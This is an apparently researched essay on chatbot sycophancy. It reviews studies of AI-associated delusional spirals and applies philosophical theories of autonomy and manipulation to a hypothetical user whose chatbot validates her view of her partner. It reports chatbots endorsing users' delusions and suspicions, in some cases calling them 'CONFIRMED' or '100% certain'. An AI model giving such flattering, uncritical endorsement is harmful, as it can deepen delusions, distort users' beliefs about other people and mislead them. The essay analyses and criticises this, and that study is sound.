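A user's delusional message had the strongest immediate effect, but that effect faded fastest. Overall, the chatbot's own earlier messages had the most influence on what it said later, and once it had said something delusional, it tended to stick to it. This complicates the usual explanation that sycophancy causes delusional spirals, because a chatbot that simply echoed the user would drop the delusion whenever the user did.

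In the model, a chatbot's delusional messages help predict the user's next ones even after accounting for what she had written before. This does not prove that the chatbot's messages caused hers, partly because the labels were imperfect. Human raters confirmed only about two-thirds of the user messages that the software labelled delusional. If the software missed a delusional message from the user but caught the chatbot's reply to it, the reply would help predict her next message even if it had no effect on her. The software also saw the three preceding messages when it labelled each one, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was.

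An experiment would settle the matter, but it would be unethical to try to make people delusional.

### What a transcript leaves out

Some of the harm may never appear in the text of a conversation. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 viewpoint article in *JMIR Mental Health*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues describe users who, over days or weeks, start to sleep badly, use the chatbot compulsively, withdraw from other people and focus increasingly on their relationship with it. This can happen even if no single reply is unsafe.

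A person's attention can narrow without her considering fewer explanations. She could think about a chatbot all day and still think of several possible reasons why a friend cancelled plans, especially if she keeps talking to people who might suggest them.

In the article, clinicians and researchers make an argument but do not measure this drift. They also warn that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. An agitated, rigid person and a calm person who is open to doubt can write similar things, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. They would therefore ask users after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief and how strongly they want to continue, and then find out how they slept.

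### One case, several possible causes

The first case of AI-associated psychosis in a peer-reviewed journal shows why causes are hard to separate. The 2025 case report by Joseph Pierre and colleagues describes a 26-year-old woman who had come to believe she was in contact with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot encouraged the belief and told her she wasn't crazy. She had no history of psychosis, and doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, treated her in hospital, according to Longreads' *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI Psychosis* (2026).

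She had also been sleeping very little and was taking prescription stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis. The delusions went away with antipsychotic medication. Three months later she became psychotic again, after she stopped the antipsychotics, restarted the stimulants and kept using chatbots intensively. Any of these could have contributed, and we can't tell from one case how much each one did.

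Cause and effect can also run the other way. People who are becoming manic often sleep less and talk more, so long nights with a chatbot may be an early symptom. Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued for more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in the conversation may be more likely to send them.

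Prior illness is another possible explanation. Of the 19 participants, 15 had at least five messages that Gemini flagged as mentioning a mental health diagnosis. However, some were self-diagnoses, and human reviewers confirmed only 6 of the 10 flags they checked. One of the publicly reported deaths that Morrin and colleagues discuss involved a man previously diagnosed with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder.

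But an existing illness doesn't rule out harm from the chatbot. Radio and television have long shaped what people's delusions are about without necessarily causing them, and chatbots may do the same. A chatbot could also make an existing belief firmer or more absorbing. Mehta and colleagues point out that many healthy people have some odd beliefs, and that clinical delusions differ from these more in conviction, preoccupation and distress than in oddness.

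### The missing base rate

Even a large collection of cases can't show that chatbots cause psychosis, because some users would have become psychotic anyway. A 2019 meta-analysis by Hannah Jongsma and colleagues found that roughly 27 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, more than 200,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in October 2025 would develop one within a year even if chatbots had no effect, and many would probably tell ChatGPT about their delusions.

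The same arithmetic makes a real effect easy to miss. If chatbots raised the risk by a tenth, they would cause over 20,000 extra cases a year, but the individual stories would look like the others. To detect the effect, researchers would have to compare rates of illness among similar people who use chatbots differently.

The available counts don't allow this comparison. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them, but clinicians can only record chatbot use they know about. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a figure that includes people who were already ill. Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians systematically report suspected cases, and that consenting patients donate their transcripts and let researchers link these to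 their health records.

### What this means for ordinary users

The 19 participants' experiences are a poor basis for predicting what will happen to a typical user, because the researchers selected people for whom something had gone badly wrong. One of them had exchanged over 121,000 messages with a chatbot. The logs show that a chatbot can keep endorsing a delusion for thousands of messages, but they are no evidence that everyone who receives a validating reply has begun to develop one.

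The Claude study is more representative, but it counts conversations, not people. If the severe conversations were spread evenly, someone who had 1,000 conversations in a year would have about a 53% chance of at least one. More likely, a small number of people return to the same belief many times and most people never have such a conversation. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they could not tell how the severe ones were distributed among users.

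Neither study shows that comfort by itself distorts beliefs. In the worst Claude conversations, the chatbot explicitly endorsed users' suspicions, calling them "CONFIRMED" or saying it was "100% certain".

For most people, a mistaken belief about someone they know is a more likely problem than delusion. Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs about what another person was thinking. For example, a user might ask Claude why her friend cancelled plans. If Claude endorses her guess and she doesn't check with the friend, she could end the friendship over something that never happened.

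## What does reflective autonomy require, and which of its conditions could validation damage?

Philosophers would disagree about whether someone who leaves a partner after a month of encouragement from a chatbot has decided autonomously. Some would ask only whether she endorses her choice, and validation rarely interferes with that. Others would ask how she reached it, whether she would listen to objections, whether she trusts her own judgment, or whether she has her facts right. Validation could weaken some of these conditions and strengthen others, but chatbot experiments have measured very few of them.

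Suppose Ruth spends a month telling a chatbot about her partner, Martin. He comes home late, forgets their plans and barely speaks at dinner. Every night the chatbot tells her that her hurt makes sense, that Martin doesn't value her and that she deserves better. She leaves him and is glad she did. She never asked Martin for his side of the story or tried to imagine it.

The chatbot comforted Ruth and endorsed her interpretation. We leave open for now whether that interpretation of Martin was right, because the verdict depends on it only under some accounts of autonomy.

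### Standing behind a choice

In a 1971 paper on free will, reprinted in Watson's collection *Free Will* (1982), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of what it is to stand behind a choice. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as leave a partner. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. The most important kind for Frankfurt is the second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, so as to understand his patients, without wanting the craving to make him take it. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition.

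Frankfurt then compares two addicts who always give in. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain, so when he takes the drug, he does so against his own will. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", doesn't care which desire he acts on. He may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants to be moved by the craving.

Later philosophers turned this into a theory of autonomy, on which people govern themselves when they act on the desires they want to act on. Ruth easily meets this condition, since she wanted to leave and wanted to act on that desire. Her failure to consider Martin's side doesn't change this, because Frankfurt allows that a person may be "capricious and irresponsible" in forming second-order volitions.

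Validation could still damage this condition. A chatbot that fuelled Ruth's anger might lead her to send a message that she disowned an hour later, as some Claude users did. Or she might stop caring which of her desires she acted on and follow whichever the chatbot approved, which would make her more like the wanton.

The standard objection, from Gary Watson, is that a second-order desire is just another desire, so it is unclear why it should represent what Ruth herself wants any better than her first-order desire does. If it needs the backing of a third-order desire, that desire needs backing too, and so on without end. Frankfurt had said that a person can stop the series by committing herself decisively, but Watson called this arbitrary. As Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt later admitted that his idea of commitment was "terribly obscure".

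In the 1990s, Frankfurt proposed that people identify with a desire when they are satisfied with it, meaning they have no interest in changing it. This stops the regress, but a soothing chatbot can easily produce such satisfaction by calming Ruth's doubts without answering them. Frankfurt added that the satisfaction must come from understanding one's own state of mind, but Ruth could meet this requirement fully without knowing anything about Martin's state of mind.

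Watson also asks about the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people to love their assigned lives. These citizens may want to have exactly the desires they were conditioned to have. Watson concedes that his own theory, which replaces second-order desires with judgments about what is worth doing, has the same problem. In *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, Hyun (1999) concludes that appealing to higher-order desires can never guarantee autonomy, since indoctrination can shape those too.

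### How she came to make it

One remedy is to add a condition about how people come to endorse their desires. Gerald Dworkin argues in *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981) that a person is autonomous only if he identifies with the influences that motivate him and that identification meets certain procedural constraints. He later called the second requirement procedural independence. It rules out influence by other people that makes the process of identification alien to the person, as hypnosis and manipulation do.

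It is hard to say why some influences are alien and others are not. Ruth's sister would influence her too, and so would a good novel about a marriage. A natural answer is that an influence is alien if it bypasses or impairs a person's ability to reflect. Whether the chatbot's influence on Ruth was alien would then depend on what it did. If it asked what she wanted from a relationship and helped her think about her replies, it engaged her judgment. If it responded more warmly whenever she criticized Martin and ignored everything kind she said about him, it may have steered her without her noticing. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, argues that even someone who meets both of Dworkin's conditions may lack autonomy.

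In a 1988 book, Dworkin described autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept or change them. This is close to the definition of reflective autonomy used here. He thought autonomy could be judged only over a long stretch of someone's life, so a single unreflective decision would not make Ruth less autonomous. The danger would be losing the habit of reflecting.

John Christman, another American philosopher, made personal history central. Mele (2020), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his test, which in simplified form has three parts:

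1. The person did not resist the way her desire developed, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it.
2. Her lack of resistance did not come from something that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

To apply the first part, we could show Ruth the month's transcripts and tell her that the chatbot would have sided with almost anyone. If she says, "I know. I needed somebody to be on my side," she passes. If she says, "I thought it was weighing up what I told it," and feels that it misled her, she probably fails, even if she is happy to be single.

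She could also fail the second part if the chats kept her up so late that she was too exhausted to think. She could fail the third if she avoided asking Martin because she suspected his answer would make it harder to leave. But Christman's minimal rationality requires only that her beliefs and desires don't obviously conflict, so she could meet it without ever wondering about him.

Critics usually object that this test relies on a hypothetical reaction. Ruth's answer might depend on whether she saw the transcripts the week after she left or a year later, or on who showed them to her. People can also hate how they acquired something and still rightly value it, as a pianist may love playing but resent a cruel teacher. Christman later asked instead whether the person would feel alienated from the desire itself after reflecting on its history, which fits the pianist's case better. *Autonomous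 by default* (Quante, 2012) assesses this version.

Christman designed his test for desires and left open whether it works for beliefs. This is a further problem in Ruth's case, because her desire to leave depends on her belief that Martin doesn't value her, and the chatbot endorsed that belief every night.

### Whether she would listen to the other side

Other theories base autonomy on the ability to respond to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) distinguishes two versions. In the first, people govern themselves only if they can recognize and act on a wide enough range of the reasons that really exist. In the second, they must be able to evaluate their motives in light of their own beliefs and desires, and change any motives that fail this evaluation.

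On the first version, Martin's side matters even if Ruth doesn't think it does. On the second, it matters if her own views commit her to hearing it. If she believes that nobody should judge a colleague without asking what happened, she has a reason of her own to ask Martin, and a good listener might have pointed that out.

However, Ruth may still be able to consider Martin's side even though she hasn't done so. Suppose his sister phones and says that he lost his job in the spring and was too ashamed to tell anyone. If Ruth reconsiders in light of this, her ability to respond to reasons is intact, even if she decides that she was still right to leave. If all she can say is that he never valued her, the month may have damaged that ability. Philosophers disagree about whether autonomy requires people to actually respond to reasons when they decide, or only that they would have done so in the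 right circumstances. Ruth's failure to consider Martin's side already counts against her autonomy on the first view, but on the second it depends on how she would respond to news like his sister's.

The main objection to the first version is that it may confuse governing oneself with governing oneself well. Someone can make terrible decisions about relationships and still make them autonomously. It is also unclear how wide the range of reasons has to be. If people had to weigh everyone's side before ending a relationship, most break-ups would not count as autonomous.

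### The people around her

Critics of the ideal of autonomy object that it overlooks relationships and dependence on others. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of autonomy have replied by making room for social ties in their theories. In their 2000 collection *Relational Autonomy*, Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar brought together feminist philosophers who wanted to revise the ideal in this way rather than abandon it.

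*Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (Baumann, 2008) distinguishes two kinds of relational account of autonomy. On causally relational accounts, relationships help people develop and exercise autonomy, or prevent them from doing so. Constitutively relational accounts treat a person's social position as part of what autonomy is, so someone in the wrong position lacks autonomy however well she reflects.

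On a causal account, we need to ask what Ruth's month with the chatbot replaced. A sister who knew Martin might have said that he seemed frightened about something, whereas the chatbot had only Ruth's view of him. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) makes a similar point about AI assistants, which, unlike human assistants, have no position of their own from which to see the user's life. But the sister might also have simply agreed with Ruth.

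Constitutive accounts focus more on how Ruth was living. Marina Oshana, who defends one, holds that autonomous people must have real control over how they live, and that someone else's power can take this control away. If Martin controlled Ruth's money and decided whom she saw, she lacked autonomy when she lived with him, even if she was content. Leaving would then make her more autonomous, even if she reasoned badly about it.

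One objection to causal accounts is that they add nothing to the definition of autonomy, because on these accounts relationships matter only through their effects on a person's ability to reflect. Constitutive accounts face the objection that they imply someone who thinks hard and freely chooses a subordinate role is not autonomous, which may encourage other people to overrule her.

Andrea Westlund's account avoids some of this. She holds that autonomous people are prepared to answer for their commitments when someone challenges them. They must see the challenge as one they should respond to, but they don't have to answer it well or lead independent lives. *Disputing Autonomy* takes a similar approach, treating autonomy as a practical matter, which people claim for themselves and dispute in others. If a friend asks Ruth, "What did Martin say about all this?", Westlund would care whether Ruth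 treats it as a fair question. A chatbot that never challenges Ruth gives her no practice at answering challenges.

### Self-trust and self-worth

Some people reflect constantly and still can't govern themselves, because they don't believe their own conclusions. The philosopher Trudy Govier argued in 1993 that autonomy therefore requires self-trust. People who trust themselves think their motives are decent and their judgment competent, and they are willing to rely on both while knowing they could be wrong. Govier discussed women whose self-trust suffered after sexual abuse as they came to doubt their own memories and reactions.

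Paul Benson reached a related view in 1994 through *Gaslight*, a film in which a husband tricks his wife into thinking she is going mad. In Benson's version, nobody is trying to deceive her. The husband sincerely believes, based on the best medical opinion of the day, that her passions and lively imagination are symptoms of an illness, and she reasonably accepts this. She can still form desires, endorse them and act on them. But she no longer regards herself as fit to answer for what she does, and Benson concludes that she has lost her freedom as an agent.

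Ruth appears to pass both tests, since a month of praise has probably left her feeling competent and worthy. Critics object that such feelings are neither necessary nor sufficient for autonomy. Shy and self-doubting people make many autonomous decisions, and flattery can make people confident without good reason. Govier herself accepted that people can trust themselves too much.

Validation could damage self-trust in a less obvious way, by making it depend on the chatbot. *Knowing oneself through and with AI* (Osler, 2025) discusses "narrative deference", Eleanor Byrne's term for treating someone else as the authority on what an important experience of one's own was like. Users may defer to a chatbot because it seems impartial and personally attentive. Osler also describes the opposite danger, that users steer a chatbot into confirming the story they prefer and mistake its agreement for an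 independent opinion.

If the chatbot first suggested that Martin didn't value Ruth and she adopted the idea, she deferred to the chatbot. If she already had the idea and kept talking until the chatbot agreed, she validated herself with its help. The transcripts might look similar in both cases.

### Do false beliefs make a choice less autonomous?

If Martin did value Ruth and was hiding the loss of his job, this would be irrelevant to autonomy on Frankfurt's account and on most others based only on a person's own attitudes and reflection. But several philosophers think that being mistaken about such facts can reduce autonomy.

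Alfred Mele imagines a king who wants to do what is best for his country, but whose staff systematically misinform him. The king reasons well and his values are his own, yet his staff have more control over what happens than he does. Suzy Killmister argued in 2013 that most theories of autonomy focus too much on how people reflect and too little on what they reflect on. Jonathan Pugh defended a related view in a 2020 book on medical ethics, a field in which doctors already have to tell patients the facts that matter to a decision.

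Nobody can know everything about a decision, so these philosophers need a way to identify which false beliefs reduce autonomy. Marchegiani offers two tests in *Undisclosed Conversational AIs*, an essay that received an honourable mention in a 2024 Oxford prize competition. Under the intention test, a false belief reduces autonomy if the person needs a true one for her choice to match her intention. Boarding a train to Cambridge because she thinks it is going to Oxford would therefore reduce her autonomy, but being wrong only about where the train goes after Oxford would not. Under the materiality test, which Marchegiani adapts from British law on informed consent, a false belief reduces autonomy if a reasonable person in the same position would take the correct information into account.

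The two tests can give different results for Ruth. If she intended to stop living with a man who didn't care about her, her false belief kept her action from matching her intention. If she just wanted to live alone, her action did match her intention, and she passes the first test. But she may still fail the second, because most reasonable people would want to know why their partner had gone quiet before deciding to leave.

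Michael McKenna, among others, disputes that false beliefs reduce autonomy. On this view, Ruth governed herself and made a mistake, just as a captain can be in full command of a ship he is steering towards the wrong port. This seems right when the mistake is bad luck, but it is less convincing in the case of the king, because the people who keep him misinformed can use his decisions for their own purposes. Ruth's case falls between these. The chatbot had no plan for her and no access to the truth about Martin, but it kept confirming a guess she might have corrected by asking him one question.

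### Beliefs about the chatbot itself

Ruth might also have false beliefs about the chatbot. Marchegiani's essay is about chatbots that users mistake for people. In it, a woman called Smith reports spam to a website's help service and patiently answers a chatbot's questions because she thinks it is a human employee and doesn't want to offend them. Marchegiani cites a study of sales calls in which a chatbot sold as well as experienced staff when customers didn't know it was a chatbot, and about 80% less when they did.

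In a 2025 article, Marchegiani extended the argument to the human-like attributes that people may ascribe to any conversational AI. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) set out its steps in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*:

1. Conversations with chatbots are likely to make users falsely believe that chatbots have some human-like attributes.
2. Such false beliefs undermine users' autonomy.
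3. So conversations with chatbots are likely to undermine users' autonomy.

The first step connects to the second because users who hold these beliefs apply the norms of human relationships to a chatbot, which those norms don't fit, so their actions no longer express what they intended. Ruth might think that the chatbot, like a loyal friend, would have spoken up if she were making a mistake, and so take its support as a sign that she wasn't. If it would have supported her anyway, she intended to rely on a friend's judgment but relied on something else.

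The first step is an empirical claim that is easy to overstate. People can treat a chatbot as a person without believing that it is one, as they do when they shout at a printer. Osler thinks that most users don't take chatbots to be conscious but experience them as "quasi-others". Experiencing a chatbot this way does not obviously involve a false belief.

The second step holds for only some false beliefs. If Ruth thinks the chatbot enjoys her jokes, that has no bearing on whether she should leave Martin. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with more feelings were, if anything, slightly less likely to. The study doesn't show that these beliefs caused people to accept or reject the advice, but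 it suggests that Ruth's decision is at greater risk if she overrates the chatbot's judgment of Martin than if she overrates its affection for her.

Marchegiani's argument is also not about validation itself, which doesn't depend on how human-like a chatbot is. A chatbot with no personality could endorse everything Ruth said, and a very human-like one could keep asking about Martin.

### Feeling autonomous

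In self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, autonomy is one of three basic psychological needs, along with competence and relatedness. People meet this need when they experience their actions as their own choice rather than the result of pressure. Psychologists measure autonomy with questionnaires that include statements such as "I feel that my decisions reflect what I really want."

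Ruth and many citizens of *Brave New World* would probably agree with that statement, because the questionnaire doesn't test how people came to want something or whether they have their facts right. Conversely, a woman who leaves a controlling partner after long and careful thought would score badly if she felt guilty and pushed into it by her family, although she met most of the philosophical conditions.

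The theory overlaps with Frankfurt's account, since both concern whether people stand behind what they do. It also gives comfort a role in autonomy. In a 1994 experiment by Deci and his colleagues, participants took on a boring task more willingly if the experimenter acknowledged that it might be dull, gave a reason for doing it and avoided pressuring them. Acknowledging people's feelings can thus help them feel autonomous without endorsing their interpretation of events.

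Huang and colleagues apply the theory to Reddit users who turn to chatbots for support, and connect autonomy with reflection on moral, existential and spiritual questions. This use of "autonomy" is closer to the philosophical sense. But someone could feel entirely free while talking to a chatbot about the meaning of life every night, and still never change her mind about anything.

### If the facts about Martin were different

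The table gives the verdict on Ruth for two versions of the story. In one, Martin was hiding the loss of his job. In the other, he had controlled and belittled her for years. Her conversations with the chatbot are the same in both.

| Account | Martin was hiding a lost job | Martin had controlled her |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Dworkin | Depends on whether the chatbot bypassed her judgment | The same |
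| Christman | Autonomous if she would accept how the chats changed her | The same, though she is more likely to accept it |
| Response to reasons | Doubtful, since she missed an important reason to stay | Autonomous if his control was among her reasons for leaving |
| Constitutively relational | Depends on how much control she has over her life now | Leaving makes her more autonomous |
| Self-trust | Autonomous, though she may trust herself too much | Autonomous, perhaps for the first time in years |
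| False beliefs | Less autonomous if her reason for leaving was that he didn't value her | Not reduced by that belief, which was probably true |
| Self-determination theory | Feels autonomous | Feels autonomous |

The chatbot could not have known which version was true unless Ruth told it enough to work that out.

### How validation can restore autonomy

The second version of the story is the basis of a serious argument that validation increases autonomy. Suppose Martin spent years telling Ruth that she overreacted, misremembered things and couldn't cope without him. By the time she writes to the chatbot, she checks each of her reactions against what he would say. She is so used to considering his side that she has lost sight of her own. When the chatbot tells her that her anger makes sense, she can start to treat it as information about her life rather than as a fault in herself.

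If Govier and Benson are right, this matters for every other condition. Ruth can't examine her desires if she dismisses them as soon as she notices them, and she can't weigh reasons if she assumes she has misread them. A chatbot that urged her to be fair to Martin would repeat what he did to her. This Ruth may be reflecting without him for the first time when she doesn't consider his side, even though that sounds like a failure of reflection.

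Clinical theory supports the argument. Marsha Linehan, whose levels of validation guide therapists, thinks that people who grow up in what she calls invalidating environments learn to distrust their own responses and look to others for what they should feel. Osler similarly argues that people build their sense of identity partly by telling their stories to others, and that a malicious partner can discourage any story in which they are capable or independent. Lonely people may have nobody to acknowledge their stories, and Osler accepts that a chatbot could help them feel recognized.

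Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that such judgments always need a comparison. Philosophers tend to compare Ruth's chatbot with a wise friend who would have asked about Martin. But Martin, her partner, has driven her friends away, so without the chatbot she may have only him to talk to.

Having chatbots comfort people like Ruth without endorsing anything doesn't answer the argument either. Martin could have acknowledged her feelings while denying her account, by saying, "I understand that you're upset, but it never happened." She may need someone to tell her that reading her messages and taking her wages is controlling behaviour. Telling her so endorses her view, which is warranted if her description is accurate.

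The argument shows that validation can increase a person's autonomy, but not that a chatbot which validates everyone increases autonomy overall. Controlling people often feel dismissed too. Martin could tell the same chatbot that Ruth disrespects him by going out without asking, and if it restored his confidence in his own judgment, she would suffer for it.

If Ruth used to ask Martin what to think and now asks the chatbot, she has changed whom she defers to without learning to rely on herself. One sign of recovered self-trust would be making her next big decision without asking the chatbot, or asking it and being willing to disagree. If she discovers that it would have supported her whatever she had said, her new confidence could collapse. But her confidence might survive, since people often gain confidence from encouragement they haven't earned and then justify that confidence by what they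 go on to do.

### What experiments would have to measure

Each account points to different evidence. The last column of the table shows what experiments on agreeing or validating chatbots have measured.

| Condition | Evidence that would bear on it | Measured so far |
|---|---|---|
| She stands behind the desire she acted on | Whether people are still glad, months later, that it moved them | No reported measurement |
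| The chatbot didn't bypass her judgment | Whether people can explain and question a choice without its help | No reported measurement |
| She would accept how her desire developed | Whether people keep it after learning how the chatbot chose its replies | No reported measurement |
| She can respond to reasons | Whether people think again when they hear the other side | Only whether they consider the other person's perspective |
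| Other people support her judgment | Whom people consult, and whether anyone challenges them | Social contact and preferences about advice, but not challenges |
| She trusts her own judgment | Whether people rely on it without checking, and whether it deserves their trust | No reported measurement |
| She has the relevant facts | Accuracy on questions with known answers | Puzzles, trivia and economic tasks, but not personal disputes |
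| She feels autonomous | Questionnaires about choice and pressure | No reported measurement |

The best evidence on how sycophantic chatbots affect people's responsiveness to reasons is mildly reassuring. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot did not reduce how much people considered the other side of a conflict, compared with a neutral one. But the study did not test whether people would revise their own account of the conflict when given the other person's.

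The conversation records from Claude are relevant to some of the other conditions, because they include users who let Claude make moral judgments for them or who regretted what they had done. The records can't show whether validation caused either, and regret is an imperfect sign of lost autonomy, since people also regret choices that were entirely their own.

Self-trust is hard to measure because it is easy to mistake for confidence. Freire and colleagues describe three experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which 1,372 people answered trick questions with the option of consulting an AI. When the AI was wrong, people did worse than those who had no AI. Yet consulting it made them more confident, even though they were relying less on their own thinking. If a questionnaire asked Ruth how confident she felt about leaving, she could score high whether she had learned to trust herself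 or only the chatbot.

An average effect could also hide benefits to some users and harm to others. Suppose a validating chatbot raised self-trust to a healthier level in the fifth of users whose partners had dismissed or controlled them, improving their autonomy by 0.5 standard deviations on some good measure. Suppose it also made everyone else slightly less willing to question themselves, reducing their autonomy by 0.125 standard deviations. The average effect would be 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.125 = 0. To detect either effect, researchers would have to ask participants about their relationships before the experiment and analyse the two groups separately.

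Christman's condition is hypothetical, but it would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could ask people facing a real but minor decision, such as whether to skip a family gathering, to discuss it with either an agreeing or a neutral chatbot. They would then show each person what the same chatbot would have said if she had leaned the other way. Someone who had talked to the agreeing chatbot would see it argue just as warmly for the opposite choice. A person would pass Christman's test if she kept her decision and didn't mind how she had reached it. If many more people failed after talking to the agreeing chatbot than after talking to the neutral one, that would be direct evidence that agreement had damaged this part of their autonomy.

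## If users want validation, does giving it respect or wrong them?

Comforting an adult who wants comfort respects her choice, and insisting on challenging her first would be paternalistic. But people also ask chatbots for judgment. A user who asks whether she was in the right and gets an automatic yes has not received the judgment she asked for, even if she likes the answer. Respect for users' wishes is therefore a good reason to comfort them but a poor reason to endorse whatever they say. It is harder to say whether such endorsement also manipulates them, because it can mislead people without anyone intending it to.

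### The argument from respect

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good, without their consent. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good is never enough to justify forcing her to act differently. Ruth, who spent a month telling a chatbot about her partner Martin, could apply this argument to her conversations. After another silent dinner, she may want half an hour of sympathy without discussing what Martin might be feeling, which people often ask of their friends. A chatbot that made her consider his side first would treat her as unable to decide what kind of conversation she needed.

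*The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) argues that companion chatbots can support autonomy, because people use them to seek connection and develop their identities. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) accepts part of this argument, despite its concerns about flattery. It says AI assistants should support personal growth, but only for users who want it, and notes that it would be hard to require people to use even their human relationships for self-improvement.

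However, this argument applies to fewer cases than it seems to. A developer who makes a chatbot slower to take sides doesn't stop Ruth from doing anything, just as a friend doesn't interfere with her life by declining to call Martin selfish. The charge of paternalism is more serious when a company or government removes an option that adults have knowingly asked for.

Mill also applied his principle only to conduct that mainly concerns the person herself. If a chatbot tells Ruth that Martin doesn't value her, based only on her account, he may lose the relationship as a result. Withholding that judgment is fair to Martin, whether or not it benefits Ruth.

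### What do users want?

The argument also assumes that users want validation, but the evidence is mixed. After brief exchanges with unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% of people most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, whereas people making economic decisions liked a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less. Both results make sense if people want more support with personal troubles than with economic decisions. But if 54.6% of people prefer a sycophantic chatbot, that is a better reason to offer it as an option than to give it to everyone.

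It is also unclear what that majority was choosing. In their three-week trial, the same researchers removed validating language from the neutral chatbot. If they did the same here, people who wanted comfort without endorsement could get it only from a chatbot that gave both. The result is good evidence that many people want to feel understood, but it gives little reason to think they would turn down an honest opinion offered with the same sympathy.

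### When the chatbot shapes the preference

Even when a user clearly prefers agreement, the chatbot might have partly caused that preference. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, point out that developers usually treat what users want as fixed and independent of the system. They argue that, over the course of a relationship, a chatbot can change both what a user wants and how she judges what she gets.

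Imagine a user who wants agreement in 40% of her conversations and an honest second opinion in the rest. A chatbot that always agrees will satisfy her 40% of the time. If she gets so used to agreement that after a year she wants it in 90% of conversations, her satisfaction will have more than doubled, although the chatbot is no better than before. A company that tracked only satisfaction would conclude that it was serving her well. (These numbers are invented, though the 28-day ChatGPT trial suggests that chatting can shift whom people want to confide in.)

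Friends and books shape our preferences too, and we don't usually distrust someone's love of opera because a friend bought her first ticket. Kirk and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell legitimate change from undue influence. They propose helping users recognize patterns in their relationship with a chatbot that they would not endorse on reflection, which is close to Christman's test of autonomy. The opera lover would probably pass that test, but someone who came to expect agreement because her chatbot always agreed with her might not.

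### Choosing without knowing, and regretting it later

Mill allowed some interference with people who don't know what they are choosing. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is time, the bystander should warn him and let him decide.

Many chatbot users, like the man at the bridge, don't know what they are choosing. Lay readers missed two in five clear endorsements, and people who talked to agreeing chatbots mostly considered them unbiased. That they chose such a chatbot therefore doesn't show that they would choose it if they knew how readily it agreed. But there is nearly always time to warn users, so their ignorance is a reason to inform them. It doesn't justify overruling those who know and still want agreement.

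People may also approve of a reply now and later wish they had received a different one. Manzini and colleagues distinguish the preferences people reveal through clicks and ratings from those they would have if they were fully informed and had time to think. Developers tend to train on the first kind because they can measure it. The two kinds can conflict, and they seem to have done so when Claude users gave higher ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs than to conversations they regretted.

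The later judgment isn't always the better one, though. Ruth may regret an angry message the next morning because she was wrong about Martin, or because he has frightened her into apologizing. Since nobody can observe what she would want under ideal conditions, a company that claimed to know could justify almost anything in her name. Asking Ruth what she wants when she is calm would be safer. If she says on Sunday that she wants the chatbot to bring up Martin's side whenever she is furious, the chatbot is following her instructions when it challenges her on Tuesday.

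### What makes influence manipulative

A company that knows its users mistake agreement for honest assessment may be manipulating them, which is worse than failing to inform them. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting her vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what is affecting her decision. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, are open. People can allow for an influence they know about, as Ruth might allow for her sister's long-standing dislike of Martin.

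People can see the content of an influence without knowing its purpose. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, give the example of graphic warnings on cigarette packets. Smokers assume that health officials put them there to discourage smoking. If the alcohol industry had bribed the officials in the hope that smokers would drink instead, the warnings would be manipulative even if they were accurate. Similarly, Ruth assumes that when the chatbot agrees with her about Martin, its agreement has something to do with him. If it agrees because agreement keeps users coming back, her assumption is false.

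Other philosophers define manipulation differently. Susser and colleagues take the first three accounts in the table from a survey by the philosopher Robert Noggle. Klenk (2021) proposes in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation is "sometimes hidden, always careless". A careless manipulator wants to influence someone but doesn't care whether that person sees good reasons for what she ends up doing.

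| Account | What makes influence manipulative | Did Ruth's chatbot manipulate her? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-rational influence | It bypasses deliberation | Yes, if its warmth convinced her where reasons should have |
| Pressure | It makes refusing costly | Not unless it made her feel guilty about disagreeing |
| Trickery | It leads someone along, as Iago leads Othello | Only if somebody wanted to lead her somewhere |
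| Hidden influence | It is intentional, covert and exploits a vulnerability | Depends on what the developer knew and intended |
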